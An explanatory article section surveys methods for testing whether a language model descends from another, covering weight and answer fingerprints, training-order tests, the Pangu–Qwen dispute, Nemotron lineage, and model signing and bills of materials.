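They tried the test on 21 models with this architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All 69 got extremely small p-values, many below 10⁻³⁰⁸, which is about the smallest number the computer's format can store accurately. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test also distinguished two versions of the chatbot Vicuna. Version 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, had a p-value too small to record, while version 1.1, which does not descend from Llama 2, had a p-value of 0.16.

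Similar training did not cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same text from different random starts, the test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2.

Because related pairs score so far from unrelated ones, a tester can use a very strict threshold, such as one in a million. The hospital could then compare its assistant with hundreds of models and still expect no false matches.

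### Changed architectures and retrained layers

Zhu and colleagues designed another version of the test for models whose units are in a different order or whose layers differ in size. It relies on each unit having a row in G that belongs with its row in U. The tester runs the same text through both models and pairs the hidden units of one with those of the other, first using only the numbers that G produces and then using only those from U. The two pairings largely agree if the models are related, but there is no reason to expect this if they are not.

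The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one in the experiments. Its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and were below 10⁻³⁰⁸ for every related pair.

The researchers replaced this part of Vicuna 1.5 one layer at a time, training each replacement from random numbers to imitate the original. The test still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2. The weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, came from the only replacement that imitated its original poorly. For the ship of Theseus case, where a maker retrains every layer in turn, this suggests that a new layer can take on recognisable features of the old one. But the rest of the model stayed in place each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would work on a model with every layer replaced.

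The test can also trace individual parts of a model. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2 models. A simpler weight comparison found that one attention matrix in the first layer of StripedHyena-Nous-7B almost certainly came from Mistral 7B (p about 10⁻¹⁸⁹), although the two models have different architectures. The same layer's U matrix showed no sign of coming from Mistral (p = 0.72). An auditor who finds a partial match like this should treat Mistral as a possible source of inherited behaviour, even though much of the model came from elsewhere.

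### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's kit, released in April 2026, combines several cheaper comparisons and runs on an ordinary processor. Its first stage compares the two models' configuration files and stops there if they match closely enough. Otherwise, the second stage compares the weights using five signals:

- Embedding anchor similarity compares how the lists of numbers that represent different tokens are arranged relative to one another.
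- Embedding norm distribution compares the sizes of those lists, which partly reflect how often each word appeared in training.
- The norm layer fingerprint compares the scaling factors in the normalisation layers.
- The layer energy profile compares how the overall size of the weights changes from the first layer to the last.
- Weight-value cosine compares the weights directly in a sample of matching layers.

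The kit combines these into a score between 0 and 1 and counts 0.70 or more as a match. It also calculates tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score.

Some of the five signals are stronger evidence than others. Normalisation factors misled Sionic AI about Solar and GLM, and unrelated models can easily have similar energy profiles. Unrelated models are much less likely to match by accident when their weights are compared directly. But when the kit can't calculate a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it drops that signal and relies on the others. A high score may therefore rest on weaker evidence when two models have different architectures than when they have the same one.

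The kit was 96.4% accurate on Cisco's 111 test pairs, and all four of its errors were related pairs that it missed. It found 93% of the related pairs, but there were so few of them that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%. It made no mistakes on ordinary fine-tunes and quantised copies. The misses involved extreme distillation or further pretraining with a completely rebuilt vocabulary.

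Cisco calls these misses fundamental limits of comparing two models' weights. That is right for a student model that started from random weights, but it seems too pessimistic for models whose vocabulary was rebuilt. Zhu and colleagues compare hidden units in the layers above the vocabulary, and replacing the vocabulary doesn't replace those units.

### Trajectories, spectra and residual signatures

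Other methods published in 2026 look for evidence that survives heavier modification. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, examine the change between parent and child. If θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent's own training began, θ_P the parent's weights and θ_C the child's, they build an artificial third model with weights

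θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The artificial model is meant to represent what the child lost or altered during fine-tuning. The researchers give the parent, the child and the artificial model the same questions and convert their answers into lists of numbers. They then use a small network, trained on known model families, to check whether the child's answers combined with the artificial model's match the parent's.

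The method can estimate how many generations separate two models. In tests on image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.85 for parents, 0.55 for grandparents and 0.4 for great-grandparents, compared with 0 to 0.2 for unrelated models. It could therefore help reject a false claim to have made a model's direct parent. But it requires the parent's starting weights and known relatives to train on, which the hospital probably wouldn't have.

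Spectral methods summarise each matrix by its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change these values. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how many directions matter in each layer's G matrix. They average the results within eight groups of layers, which gives each model a fingerprint of eight numbers, and score two models by the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

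Because the fingerprint always has eight numbers, it can compare models of different depths. A version of Mistral 7B cut from 32 layers to 26 still scored 0.92 against the original. The highest score among the 14 unrelated pairs in the main test was 0.23, but two random lists of only eight numbers would have a squared correlation above that nearly a quarter of the time. Larger tests will probably turn up unrelated models with higher scores.

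Thakur and Khoury use the products of matrices. Multiplying a layer's output matrix by its input matrix gives a square matrix, M, that stays the same when the hidden units change order. Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix (the matrix that leaves its input unchanged) in every model of this type, related or not. They subtract that component to get

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

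where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix. They then take the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R and average it over the layers. In small test models, subtracting the shared component cut the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

| Method | Related models | Unrelated models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
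| Cisco's kit | 51 of 55 pairs found | 0 of 56 pairs flagged | Downloadable weights |
| Shang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 family | 97% found | 2% flagged | Parent's starting weights and known relatives |
| Shang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 family | 99% found | 1% flagged | The same |
| He and colleagues | Scores of 0.91 to 1.00 | Scores of 0.00 to 0.23 | Layers with a G matrix |
| Thakur and Khoury, Llama 2 | Scores of 0.34 to 1.00 | Scores of 0.0004 or less | Same depth and width |

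These results come from different sets of models, so they don't show which method is best. The 0.34 in the last row is the score for CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 extensively on code. That is much lower than the 0.995 for Llama 2's chat version, but still hundreds of times higher than the score for any unrelated model.

Thakur and Khoury call two models related if the pair scores higher than every unrelated control. With the seven controls they had for Llama 2, the p-value can't go below 1/8, however far the pair scores above the controls. The permutation test avoids this limit because the tester can make as many controls as they want. But it is less useful for estimating how much further training a model has had, since nearly all related pairs get the same tiny p-value.

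Comparing weights may not link a distilled model to its teacher. Thakur and Khoury trained students from fresh weights on a teacher's outputs, and these students scored about 0.002 against the teacher, no higher than unrelated models. He et al. report a score of 0.98 between a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but DeepSeek made that student by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's answers. The high score therefore reflects the student's starting weights and is not evidence that the test detects distillation.

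### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a high score between the weights of models A and B is equally consistent with A being the parent, B being the parent, or both descending from a third model. An accusation of copying usually depends on which of these is true.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to infer the direction from extreme weights. They measure how common these are by kurtosis, which for a set of weights w with mean μ is

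E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here E means the average. Because the differences are raised to the fourth power, a few extreme weights can raise the kurtosis considerably. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the image models studied, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. Of two models linked by fine-tuning, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent.

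To recover a whole family, the method first groups models whose weights are close together. It then searches for the tree with the shortest total distance between parents and children, with a penalty for any link that goes against the kurtosis rule. On four collections of 105 image models, it got between 83% and 100% of the links right, counting a link as correct only if its direction was also right.

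The user has to know what kind of training each model had, because the rule reverses for general training. Horwitz and colleagues treated each later version of Stable Diffusion as more generally trained than the last, so they reversed the rule for that family. They got every link right except one, identifying version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two are siblings.

The kurtosis rule works less well on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 of them from 16 families. Given a parent and child, the rule correctly identified which was the parent 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For children trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods, its accuracy was only 53.3%.

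Li and colleagues do better by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose the parent has weights P and two children have weights P + u and P + v. The directions from the parent to the children are u and v, which are usually almost perpendicular because different training data push the weights in different directions. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the sibling are −u and v − u, which are partly aligned because both contain −u. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0 at the parent and 0.71 at the child. The model with the lower value is therefore the likely parent.

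In real language models, the averages were 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child. The method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% of the time with every available witness. A variant that compares only the main directions of change also identified the original base model in all 16 families.

The rule works when the cosine similarity between u and v is less than half the length of u divided by the length of v, so it can fail when the child has changed much less than the witness. If the contractor only lightly fine-tuned the hospital's assistant, the hospital should look for a witness that has also changed little.

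It is harder to tell a parent and child from two siblings. Li and colleagues' method did this with 82.4% accuracy, with both kinds of pair weighted equally. That is too unreliable to support an accusation on its own, because two companies that separately fine-tuned the same public model may have done nothing wrong. The method also needs at least one other model from the same family. The researchers measured its accuracy against the lineages developers had declared on Hugging Face, and they didn't test it against deliberate tampering.

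### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its layers contain many separate blocks of hidden units, called experts, only some of which process each token. A developer can make such a model by copying an ordinary model's layers into the experts and training further, which costs much less than starting from scratch. Because the two architectures differ, comparing the full sets of weights could not by itself settle the question.

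In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which measures how spread out the weights are. This gave curves for each model from the first layer to the last. The correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's was 0.927, which the group took as a sign of copying.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the allegation. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that the architecture contained important innovations of its own. It acknowledged using some of other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Borrowed code doesn't show where the weights came from, since a developer can run the same code on newly initialised weights.

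Critics replied on GitHub that the same calculation also gave high correlations for other models with no suspected connection. If the standard deviations in three layers of one model are 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024, and those in another are 0.030, 0.035 and 0.040, the correlation is exactly 1 because both rise in equal steps, even though the individual weights could be completely unrelated.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested this fingerprint more systematically. The fingerprint gave high scores to models that shared a parent, but its scores for independent models overlapped substantially with its scores for different-sized models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models in a series share a training process, so a similar training recipe might raise the score without any copying.

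Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that separates the groups better. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights, then correlate the results across layers. When the average weight is close to zero, as it usually is, the result for each matrix is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. Their measure is therefore nearly the same as the one used against Huawei, although it covers more of each model's matrices. It may be a better guide to which company trained a model, but as evidence of copying, it has much the same weakness.

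The correlation of 0.927 was a reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it did not show that Huawei had copied Qwen. A much stronger test would match the hidden units in Pangu's experts with those in Qwen's layers, using the method that Zhu and colleagues developed for changed architectures. They tried it on pruned and retrained layers rather than on experts, so a tester would first need to check that it works on mixture-of-experts models with a known parent. Huawei has published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could run the test without its cooperation. A close match across many layers would be very hard to explain without copying. If there were no match, Huawei could still have trained Pangu on Qwen's answers.

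## Testing for descent from a model's answers

If the contractor runs the purchasing assistant on its own servers, the hospital can send prompts and read the answers, but it can't compare weights. It can still look for signs of the parent model in the answers, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's ways of answering. But two models can also answer alike for reasons unrelated to descent.

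### Counting agreements

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a candidate parent the same short, unfinished texts and count how often both produce the same first token. They avoid texts like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish identically.

No particular rate of agreement proves descent, because the rate depends on how much fine-tuning changed the model. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models. These should resemble the candidate parent in purpose and ability but can't be the suspect's ancestors. For each control, the tester calculates

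z = (a − b) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where a is the suspect's agreement rate with the candidate parent, b is its rate with the control, m is the average of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. The result is the gap between the rates in standard deviations.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 40%. The average is 50%, so the denominator is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 0.0224, and z is 0.2/0.0224, or about 8.9. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The formula is meant for rates measured on separate sets of prompts, but the tester uses the same prompts for both, which usually makes the test a little too cautious.

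The candidate has to beat every control, and the researchers use stricter p-value thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

They tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 10 pretrained models and 100 derived ones, all with 1 to 4 billion weights. Bench-B has 57 pretrained models and 383 derived ones, all with under 1 billion weights. In the table, precision is the share of links the test reported that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the test found.

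| Prompts per model | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. When the tester already suspected one particular parent, precision was close to 100%.

Using more prompts identified more real parents but also produced more false links. The z-test only measures whether the suspect agrees with the candidate more often than with the controls, and with enough prompts it can detect small differences that descent didn't cause. Suppose an unrelated candidate would agree with the suspect on 55% of all prompts, and the closest control on 54%. With 1,000 prompts, z would be about 0.45, too low to count as a link. With 100,000 prompts, z would be about 4.5, high enough to count as one.

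More prompts also can't help when another model resembles the child more closely than its parent does. The true parent was the closest match in 93% of cases on Bench-A and 89% on Bench-B, and recall with 3,000 prompts was already near those limits.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes specialised models for fields such as medicine. The hospital should therefore include medical and business models among its controls. It could also use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which known models disagree. Nikolić and colleagues picked each prompt from 64 candidates this way and got about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000.

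A similar approach works for image generators. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues compare visual features of a suspect model's pictures with those of pictures from a pool of base models. They report high accuracy across seven widely used models and their fine-tuned versions.

### How unrelated models come to agree

A model's most likely next word reflects the text it learned from, so two models trained separately on the same text will often choose the same word. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from the Pythia models, a family built for research. It compares Pythia-1.4B with a twin that the developers trained separately on the same collection of text with the duplicates removed. Pythia-1.4B chose the same word as its twin on 79.8% of prompts,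 but the same word as one of its own fine-tunes on only 77.1%.

None of the ten controls from Bench-A agreed with Pythia-1.4B on more than 64.5% of prompts, so the agreement test would have wrongly classified the twins as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from Pythia's own training data, which may have raised the twins' agreement. A control trained on the same data would have exposed the mistake, but developers rarely publish such a model.

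A shared teacher can cause the same problem. Suppose two companies each train a model from new random weights on answers from the same commercial chatbot. Both students imitate the chatbot, so they resemble each other even though neither descends from the other. If a tester checks one student against a list of possible parents that includes the other student but not the chatbot, the test may well identify the other student as the parent.

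Shared style is a risk mainly for chat models, because many of them open their answers with the same few stock phrases. Suppose two unrelated models begin 30% of their answers with the same stock word and agree on 40% of the rest. Their total agreement is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, close to the 60% in the first example. The z-score would be about 8 against a control that doesn't use the stock opening and agrees 40% of the time. Controls that share the suspect's style would remove most of this effect.

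### The training-order test

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that doesn't give a false match just because two models share training data. Developers normally shuffle their training examples randomly, and a model tends to remember the later ones slightly better. A fine-tuned copy keeps some of this pattern. The parent's developer can take a sample of its training examples, measure the probability the suspected copy assigns to each, and check whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities.

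For each training example x, they calculate

log q(x) − log r(x)

where q is the suspect's probability for the example and r is the probability from a reference model that had nothing to do with the training run. Subtracting the second term allows for some texts being easier to predict than others, and it cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. They then take the rank correlation between the results and the examples' positions in the training order.

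If the suspect has no connection with the parent's training run, its probabilities can't depend on how the developer shuffled the training examples. As in the permutation test on weights, the developer can compare the true order with random reshuffles to get a valid p-value. This works even if the suspect's maker trained on the same documents, because a separate run would have shuffled them independently.

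In practice, a standard formula replaces the reshuffling. With n examples, the correlation for an unrelated model has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a million examples that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero. The researchers typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples to detect them.

They tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open research models, with between 1 and 12 billion weights. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. A widely used Pythia model is documented as trained on the deduplicated text, but its p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original text and 0.91 for that of the deduplicated text.

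Heavy further training weakened the signal but did not always destroy it. One OLMo model still showed traces of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although detecting them took 256 million tokens of queries.

The test clearly missed three small Pythia fine-tunes. All three had become much worse at predicting the kind of text in Pythia's training data, and Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a maker can escape detection only by badly damaging the model. This damage may not deter makers much, because a specialised model can do its job well while predicting general text badly. One of the three is a finance model, judging by its name.

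The test also indicates the direction of descent, which agreement counts don't. A model that existed before the developer shuffled the data can't reflect the order, so a low p-value shows that the suspect didn't come first. But it doesn't quite prove that the suspect inherited weights. Pythia's developers trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order. Four of them, with 1.4 to 12 billion weights, gave p-values below 10⁻²³ for that order, although none descends from another. A tester should therefore check whether the developer has published the order or used it for other models.

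The main obstacle is getting access to the order of the training data and to the suspect's probabilities. Usually only the parent's developer knows the order, since most developers keep their data private. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. If the suspect's probabilities aren't available, the tester needs a way to estimate them from its answers. On one OLMo model, sampling a single answer per prompt gave a p-value of 0.00016 with 3 million prompts.

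The researchers estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test would take 56 million very short requests, which a provider would probably notice.

A developer can sometimes run a related test on text without querying the suspect. The developer repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original parent compared with the retrained versions. This worked with as few as 320 tokens on tiny models made for the experiment. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the results varied widely. Repeating even a small part of a large model's training is expensive, and fine-tuning the suspect weakened the test.

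### Finding several ancestors

The agreement test works poorly on models with several ancestors, such as merged models and models at the end of a chain of fine-tunes. When there are several candidates, the test reports a link only if the best match beats all the others by a significant margin, so it can report no link when two ancestors have nearly equal scores.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* offers a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead. The tester first measures the distance between the suspect's answers and each candidate's. The tester then shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt and recalculates, to check whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the tester adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. The process stops when no remaining candidate passes the test, so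 the set can be empty.

With a 95% confidence level and two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both ancestors 96% of the time. The sets it returned contained 2.1 models on average, so they included few false ancestors. The main experiments used models with up to about 3 billion weights and 100,000 prompts per model.

The proof of the 95% guarantee defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's. The guarantee therefore concerns similarity, and the link from similarity to descent remains an assumption. A grandparent's answers are usually less similar than a parent's, and when they are, the guarantee doesn't cover the grandparent, though the method often found it in the experiments.

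The experiments were also easier than many real cases because, apart from the true ancestors, each list contained only models unrelated to the suspect. The hospital's list would probably include siblings of its assistant, which could look as closely related to it as its parent does.

The researchers also propose using the p-value as a score for how likely it is that a model was not derived from another. This is risky because a high p-value could mean that the real parent was missing from the list or that the tester used too few prompts.

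### Shared mistakes

Scholars work out how manuscripts descend from one another by looking for variants that one scribe introduced and later scribes copied. *Stemma*, published in July 2026 by three Oxford researchers, applies this idea to models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The tester looks for questions where the parent model chooses the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options and prefers it by a clear margin, while an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.

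For each parent, the researchers kept the best 40 of 3,000 exam questions. They asked the suspect model each question with the four options in four different orders, and counted how many of the 160 answers repeated the parent's mistake. Choosing the questions requires the parent's internal scores for each option, but testing the suspect model requires only its written answers.

The researchers tested 770 pairs of models from seven groups of relatives, three of which came from Qwen. Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stemma scored 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it identified 87.8% of the related ones. That 1% is only about seven of the 672 unrelated pairs, so the true false-positive rate could be noticeably higher or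 lower.

The agreement test scored only 0.556 on the same pairs. The main reason seems to be prompt formatting. Chat models normally receive each prompt inside a template that adds text, while basic pretrained models receive the prompt alone. This difference changes the first word of an answer even when the meaning stays the same. When the researchers sent every model plain prompts, the agreement test scored 0.988, slightly higher than Stemma's 0.965, but Stemma still found more related pairs at the strict 1% threshold.

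The hospital usually can't remove the contractor's template or system prompt, so the results with mixed formats are more relevant to it. Stemma also did well when the researchers changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or asked the model to reason first. But a purchasing assistant might refuse to answer exam questions.

The benchmark doesn't show whether Stemma can identify a teacher. Its distilled models started from another model's weights, and the researchers counted only the source of those weights as family. They warn against making an accusation based on a score alone.

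### Natural features and planted marks

All the tests described so far rely on features that ordinary training leaves in a model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues call such methods passive in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025). In proactive methods, the owner plants a mark in the model before release, such as a set reply to a secret phrase.

LLMPrint is a passive method. It searches for strange prompts that make the parent slightly prefer one of two arbitrary words. Derived models tend to keep that preference, while unrelated models have different ones. In tests on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised versions of five base models, LLMPrint reportedly identified most descendants with almost no false positives.

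Other researchers got very different results with LLMPrint. It was 95% accurate in the provenance-set study, which compared the models' scores for each token. In the Stemma study, which used only written answers and mixed formats, it scored 0.516, barely better than guessing. An accuracy figure for these tests therefore means little unless the reader knows what the tester could see and how the prompts reached the model.

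Planted marks make a coincidental match much less likely. If an owner trains a model to answer a secret phrase with eight random digits, an unrelated model that produced eight digits at random would have a 1 in 100 million chance of matching. The mark also identifies a particular ancestor, because an unmarked relative won't answer the phrase with those digits. But the owner can't mark copies that people have already downloaded. Planting a mark also alters the model, which may make it slightly worse. Li and Kim's tests show that owners shouldn't assume such a mechanism is secure. The hospital could use a mark only with help from the parent model's owner.

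Although Ha and colleagues tried altered images and weights, most of these methods assume that nobody is trying to defeat them.

### Nemotron and Qwen

NVIDIA's Nemotron models offer a useful test because their documented origins differ. NVIDIA made some from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and some from weights it had trained itself. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether two methods would reflect these origins. The researchers, who work for Cisco and another company, VAIL, wanted to know how well a publisher's nationality indicates where a model came from, since governments and companies often use nationality as a measure of risk.

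The first method applied the weight comparisons in Cisco's Model Provenance Kit to a catalogue of 184 models. The second, from VAIL, covered 1,159 models. It runs fixed text through each model and summarises how the model turns that text into scores for the next token. VAIL calls this summary a behavioural fingerprint. A customer who sees only written answers couldn't use the method, because it requires those scores.

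For each Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbours (15 in Cisco's catalogue and 100 in VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models. The table gives the average share of Qwen neighbours for each group, with the range in brackets.

| Documented source of weights | Models (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours (Cisco) | Models (VAIL) | Qwen share of neighbours (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
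| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% (7–33%) | 27 | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% (7–33%) | 10 | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% (0–0%) | 9 | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| All Nemotron models | 37 | 15.3% | 46 | 21.7% |

Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's. The Nemotron models built on Qwen had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected from those shares by Cisco's method (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 times as many by VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). For all Nemotron models together, the ratios were 1.27 by Cisco's method and 1.46 by VAIL's, though Cisco's interval of 0.99 to 1.56 just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by either method.

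The researchers then tested whether the three groups followed the expected order, with Qwen-based models first, NVIDIA's own second and Llama-based models last. They randomly reassigned the models to the groups 100,000 times. The p-value was 0.00001 for Cisco's method, the lowest possible with that many reassignments, and 0.00002 for VAIL's. Both are probably too low, because many Nemotron models are different sizes or versions from one series and so aren't fully independent evidence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results look more certain than they are.

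They describe the findings as "evidence of concordance with documented lineage", not as an independent reconstruction of how NVIDIA trained the models. NVIDIA's documents supplied both the groups and the direction of descent, and the two methods showed only that the similarities fit those documents. Differences between groups are also weak evidence about any single model. In Cisco's results, the Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own both ranged from 7% to 33%, so a model with a 20% share could have come from either group.

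The methods disagreed most about the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. In Cisco's comparison of weights, about as many of their neighbours were Qwen models as chance would produce, but in VAIL's comparison of behaviour the share was higher. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without sharing its weights. The gap could also be due to chance, since this group has only nine or ten models, or to the two catalogues containing different models. To test the first explanation, an investigator would need to know how much Qwen output, if any, NVIDIA used to train each model.

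## Signatures, disclosures and proofs of how a model was trained

The tests described so far infer a model's descent from its weights or answers. If every maker kept honest records, the hospital could look up where its purchasing assistant came from. Today's records are good evidence that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. They are much weaker evidence of what the publisher did before signing, which is when a contractor would train in a preference for one supplier.

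### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If the hospital's copy of a model has the same hash as the contractor's, the two files are identical. Hashes can't be used to detect near matches, because changing one weight changes about half the bits in the hash. A quantised copy's hash therefore differs from its parent's as much as the hash of an unrelated model would.

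A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The publisher uses a private key to calculate the signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. The signing program first makes a list of each file's path and hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). One signature covers the whole list, so swapping the tokenizer or changing the weights invalidates the signature. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that spares them from guarding a long-term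 key.

The hospital has to check whose signature it is, because a stranger can tamper with a model and then validly sign it with their own key. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models but only one belongs to Meta. Security researchers set up the others to show that a familiar name isn't enough.

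A valid signature from the right company can also cover a compromised model. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, from which training then restarted. If the company had signed the model at the end of that run, the signature would still have been valid.

OpenSSF released the first version of its signing software in April 2025 and an update with support for hardware security keys that October. NVIDIA adopted the software early, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, has worked with the project on software that signs models during upload and checks them on arrival. As of July 2026, the project still hoped that PyTorch and other programs that load models would check signatures automatically. Without that,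 most of the protection depends on users running the check themselves or trusting the site they download from.

### Model cards and bills of materials

A model card is a page where a developer describes a model, often including its parent and training data. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the base model in one field and specify in another whether the new model is, for example, a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy. Most published family trees are based on these fields. But the platform doesn't verify them, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models had no model card. If each maker in a chain had a two-in-three chance of recording the parent, a chain with three links would be complete about 30% of the time.

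*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) argues that model cards are poorly suited to tracing a model's lineage and hard for software to read. It proposes a standard machine-readable record in which a new model's entry refers to its parent's, so that developers don't have to retype the details the two models share and risk getting them wrong.

An AI bill of materials takes the same idea further and is modelled on the lists of components that some software companies provide. Cisco recommends that it cover the base checkpoint, how the model was derived from it, major datasets, any models used to generate training data, teacher and reward models, licences, and anyone who keeps access after deployment. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for models and datasets.

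These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a parent model turns out to contain a backdoor, a company with complete records can look up every product that descends from it. OpenSSF hopes to feed signed records into a program called GUAC, which could do this search and produce bills of materials automatically. Maruseac calls this an ideal that may be a few years away.

A bill of materials is also harder to check for a model than for ordinary software. A scanner can often recognise a known library inside a program, but training data don't remain in a model as a separate component that a scanner could detect. So far, readers mostly have to trust the maker's list.

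Signing the list would show who made each claim and prevent others from quietly changing it, though it wouldn't make the claims true. Google (2025) described tamper-proof records of this kind as a future goal. Fifteen months later, OpenSSF was still working on the format for version 2 of its standard, which would allow signed statements such as "model B is a quantised copy of model A". One proposed design put each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could then delete a line. This is a serious flaw for tracing descent, because a model whose parent had been deleted from the record would look the same as a model with no parent.

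Some of these statements would be easy to test. Anyone with model A and the same conversion software could quantise it again and compare the result with B. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, because the checker would also need the training data.

### A model fine-tuned twice

Suppose a laboratory publishes a signed general-purpose model. A medical software firm downloads it, verifies the signature, fine-tunes the model on clinical text, and publishes the result with its own signature and a model card naming the laboratory's model as the parent. The hospital's contractor fine-tunes the firm's model on past orders and delivers the finished assistant as signed files with a bill of materials. The hospital now has three valid signatures.

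| What could go wrong | Would checking signatures reveal it? | What else might? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the assistant's weights after the contractor signs | Yes | Comparing hashes |
| The contractor names the wrong parent | No | Comparing weights with the named parent |
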